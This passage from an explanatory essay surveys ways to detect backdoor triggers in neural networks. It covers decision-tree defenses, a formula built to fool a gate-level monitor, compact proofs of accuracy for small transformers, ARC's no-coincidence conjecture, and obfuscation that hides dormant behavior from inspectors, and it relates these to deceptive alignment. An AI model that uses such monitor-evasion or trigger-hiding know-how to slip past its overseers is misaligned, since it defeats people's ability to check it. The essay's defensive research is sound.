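*Decision trees* allow a much faster defense. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. Suppose all inputs are equally likely, each tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and ε is 2^−40. A random input reaches a given leaf at depth 20 or more with probability at most 2^−20, so it reaches one of f's leaves that deep with probability below 0.1%. The trigger is a random input for f, so its leaf in f is almost certainly at depth 19 or less.

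Let k be the depth of that leaf in f and k* the depth of the trigger's leaf in f*. All inputs that agree with the trigger on the bits along both paths reach the same two leaves, so f and f* differ on all of them. These inputs make up at least 2^−(k + k*) of all inputs, and the rules limit the fraction on which f and f* differ to 2^−40. So k + k* is at least 40, and k* is at least 21. The defender can reject whenever the input reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more, and will be right more than 99.9% of the time.

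This strategy runs the tree once, on the suspicious input, and uses no other examples. Christiano and colleagues call such a defense *mechanistic* because it examines how the function produces its output. They think this kind of defense might carry over to deceptive alignment, where a monitor would look for the part of the model that has classified training as over, but they say they have few examples of such defenses.

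One obvious extension fails. A monitor could check whether each gate in a formula receives an unusual combination of values. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. The original function outputs 1 when the last two bits are both 1. The backdoored version also outputs 1 when every bit except the last is 1. Read arranged its "and" and "or" gates so that each one receives every combination of values on at least an eighth of random inputs. For four bits x1 to x4, it is

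> ((x1 or (x4 and x2)) and x2, or (x4 and x3)) and x3.

Each gate looks ordinary when the trigger is present, so the monitor detects nothing unusual. Multiplying out the formula exposes the backdoor as the term "x1 and x2 and x3", and the corresponding term for longer inputs is almost never true. A mechanistic defense may therefore need to rewrite a network before monitoring it, and nobody has a general method for finding the right rewriting.

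### Proofs that use the mechanism

Someone who understood a network well enough could prove in advance that it behaves well, without trying every input or relying on a monitor that has to work every time. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head. The models' task is to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, which they do 99.92% of the time on average.

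The researchers found that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights, so the largest number dominates the output. They used this explanation to write computer-assisted proofs of lower bounds on a model's accuracy. Running a model on all 64^4 sequences, about 17 million, also proves its accuracy, and gives the exact figure.

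A shorter proof uses the fact that the head outputs a weighted average. For the sequence 3, 9, 5, 2, it checks sequences that contain only 9, the final 2 and one of the other numbers, such as 9, 3, 3, 2 and 9, 5, 5, 2. If the model answers 9 on all such sequences, it must also answer 9 when 3 and 5 appear together, because mixing them is never worse than the worse of the two alone. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, regardless of sequence length.

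Still shorter proofs avoid listing these cases by bounding parts of the model separately, but separate bounds lose information. Suppose one part contributes y to a score and another contributes −y, where y is between 0 and 10. The total is always 0, but adding the two separate minimums gives −10. Gross and colleagues reduce such losses by moving the average effect of y from one part into the other before taking minimums.

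| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Bound the parts separately, moving averages | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, without moving averages | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Also use the cheapest approximations of two parts | 2^21 | 28.3% |

The second proof takes about 4 million times less computation than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points weaker. This is good evidence that an explanation of a network can replace most of a search. The reduction in computation would be far larger for longer inputs. With twenty numbers instead of four, there are about 10^36 sequences, while the second proof would need only around 10^8 steps, though its bound might get worse.

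These proofs concern average accuracy, which is a weak guarantee against rare triggers. A bound of 95.3% leaves about 790,000 of the 17 million sequences unproved, and any of them could be a trigger. For a network this small, one could run the model on all of them. For a language model, even a tiny unproved fraction of 10^94 prompts would be too many to run.

The main obstacle to extending these proofs to longer and deeper models is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. Each matrix in the attention head is close to a very simple matrix, but differs from it in small ways with no describable pattern. These differences mostly cancel. Without an explanation for the cancellation, a proof has to assume that they add up in the worst possible way, which makes the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. One such proof gave no useful guarantee about accuracy. The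 assumed errors can grow with each added layer, as they do in the relaxations that treat units separately. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with typical-case estimates, which would no longer be proofs.

### Whether every absence has a reason

Compact proofs can work only if a network's good behavior has a reason that can be written down briefly. Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, which Eric Neyman posted in February 2025, states the hope that such reasons exist as a mathematical conjecture. The conjecture builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has an explanation.

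The conjecture concerns *reversible circuits* that take 3n bits and return 3n bits. A reversible circuit never gives the same output for two different inputs. The striking property, P, is that no input ending in n zeros has an output ending in n zeros. If the allowed inputs are those ending in n zeros, and the behavior is an output ending in n zeros, then P means that the circuit has no trigger.

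A circuit that shuffles its inputs randomly would have property P only by an extreme coincidence. If n is 10, there are about a million allowed inputs, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of triggering the behavior. The expected number of triggers is 1,024, and the probability of having none is about e^−1024, or 10^−445. Some circuits have P for a clear reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

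The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time checker that reads a circuit and a string of advice, and that meets two conditions:

- for every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes the checker accept;
- for 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

The advice serves as the explanation. Deciding whether a circuit has property P is coNP-hard, because one can build a reversible circuit that has a trigger exactly when a given formula is satisfiable. If the conjecture required 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists reject. The conjecture is much more plausible because it allows the checker some mistakes.

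The same mistakes limit what the checker could do for safety. Suppose that a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the remaining 2n with no visible pattern. Ignoring the unchanged bits, the expected number of triggers is 1, so the circuit has none with a probability of about 37%. The checker has to accept every such circuit that has no trigger, and it may be unable to tell these circuits from the others. Its acceptance would therefore mean only that the absence of triggers is believable, and a circuit designed to mislead it could still have one. Good advice could also be very hard to find, since the conjecture is only that it exists.

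ARC wants explanations of this kind for whole neural networks, even if people can't understand them. A program could use them to flag inputs on which a model produces its usual output for an unusual reason, or to improve estimates of rare outputs. ARC says it might change its research direction if the conjecture turned out to be false.

There is still little evidence for the conjecture. Neyman reports that in experiments with small reversible circuits, the reason a circuit had property P was obvious from looking at it. Small circuits have little room for complicated reasons, so this is weak evidence about large ones. *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* proves that under a further assumption, the conjecture implies an arbitrarily stronger version of itself, which gives skeptics more ways to refute it.

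The same reasoning can help an inspector who has found a suspicious rule but cannot tell whether any input satisfies it. Suppose a model misbehaves when the SHA-512 hash of its input is all zeros. SHA-512 turns any input into 512 bits that look random, and nobody has proved that some input gives all zeros. But there are 2^1024 inputs of 1,024 bits, and if the hash behaves like a random function, the probability that none of them gives all zeros is about e^(−2^512). Unless there is a known reason why no input would give all zeros, the inspector should assume that the model has a trigger.

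### The form of premise 6 that survives

One version of premise 6 follows from premise 2. A method that inspects the weights is still an algorithm, so if P and NP differ, no fast method can correctly decide, for every network, whether any input triggers the behavior. This adds nothing to the hardness result, and it doesn't rule out methods that reject some safe networks or that work only on networks with readable structure.

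A stronger result holds when the supplier of a network is an adversary. Under the assumptions behind the obfuscation theorem, the supplier can hide a dormant behavior from any efficient inspector, even one who is looking at the trigger. The inspector's best response is to ask for the training record as well as the weights, or to refuse networks from suppliers who will not provide it.

The skeptical argument depends on premise 6 holding for models that developers train themselves, and nobody has shown that it does. Ordinary training has no secret key, and developers can save every step of it. It is an open empirical question whether those records and the finished weights are enough to find a dormant mechanism in a large language model. The small transformers show that understanding a network can replace searching over its inputs, but they have only one layer and perform a task that can be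 described in one sentence.
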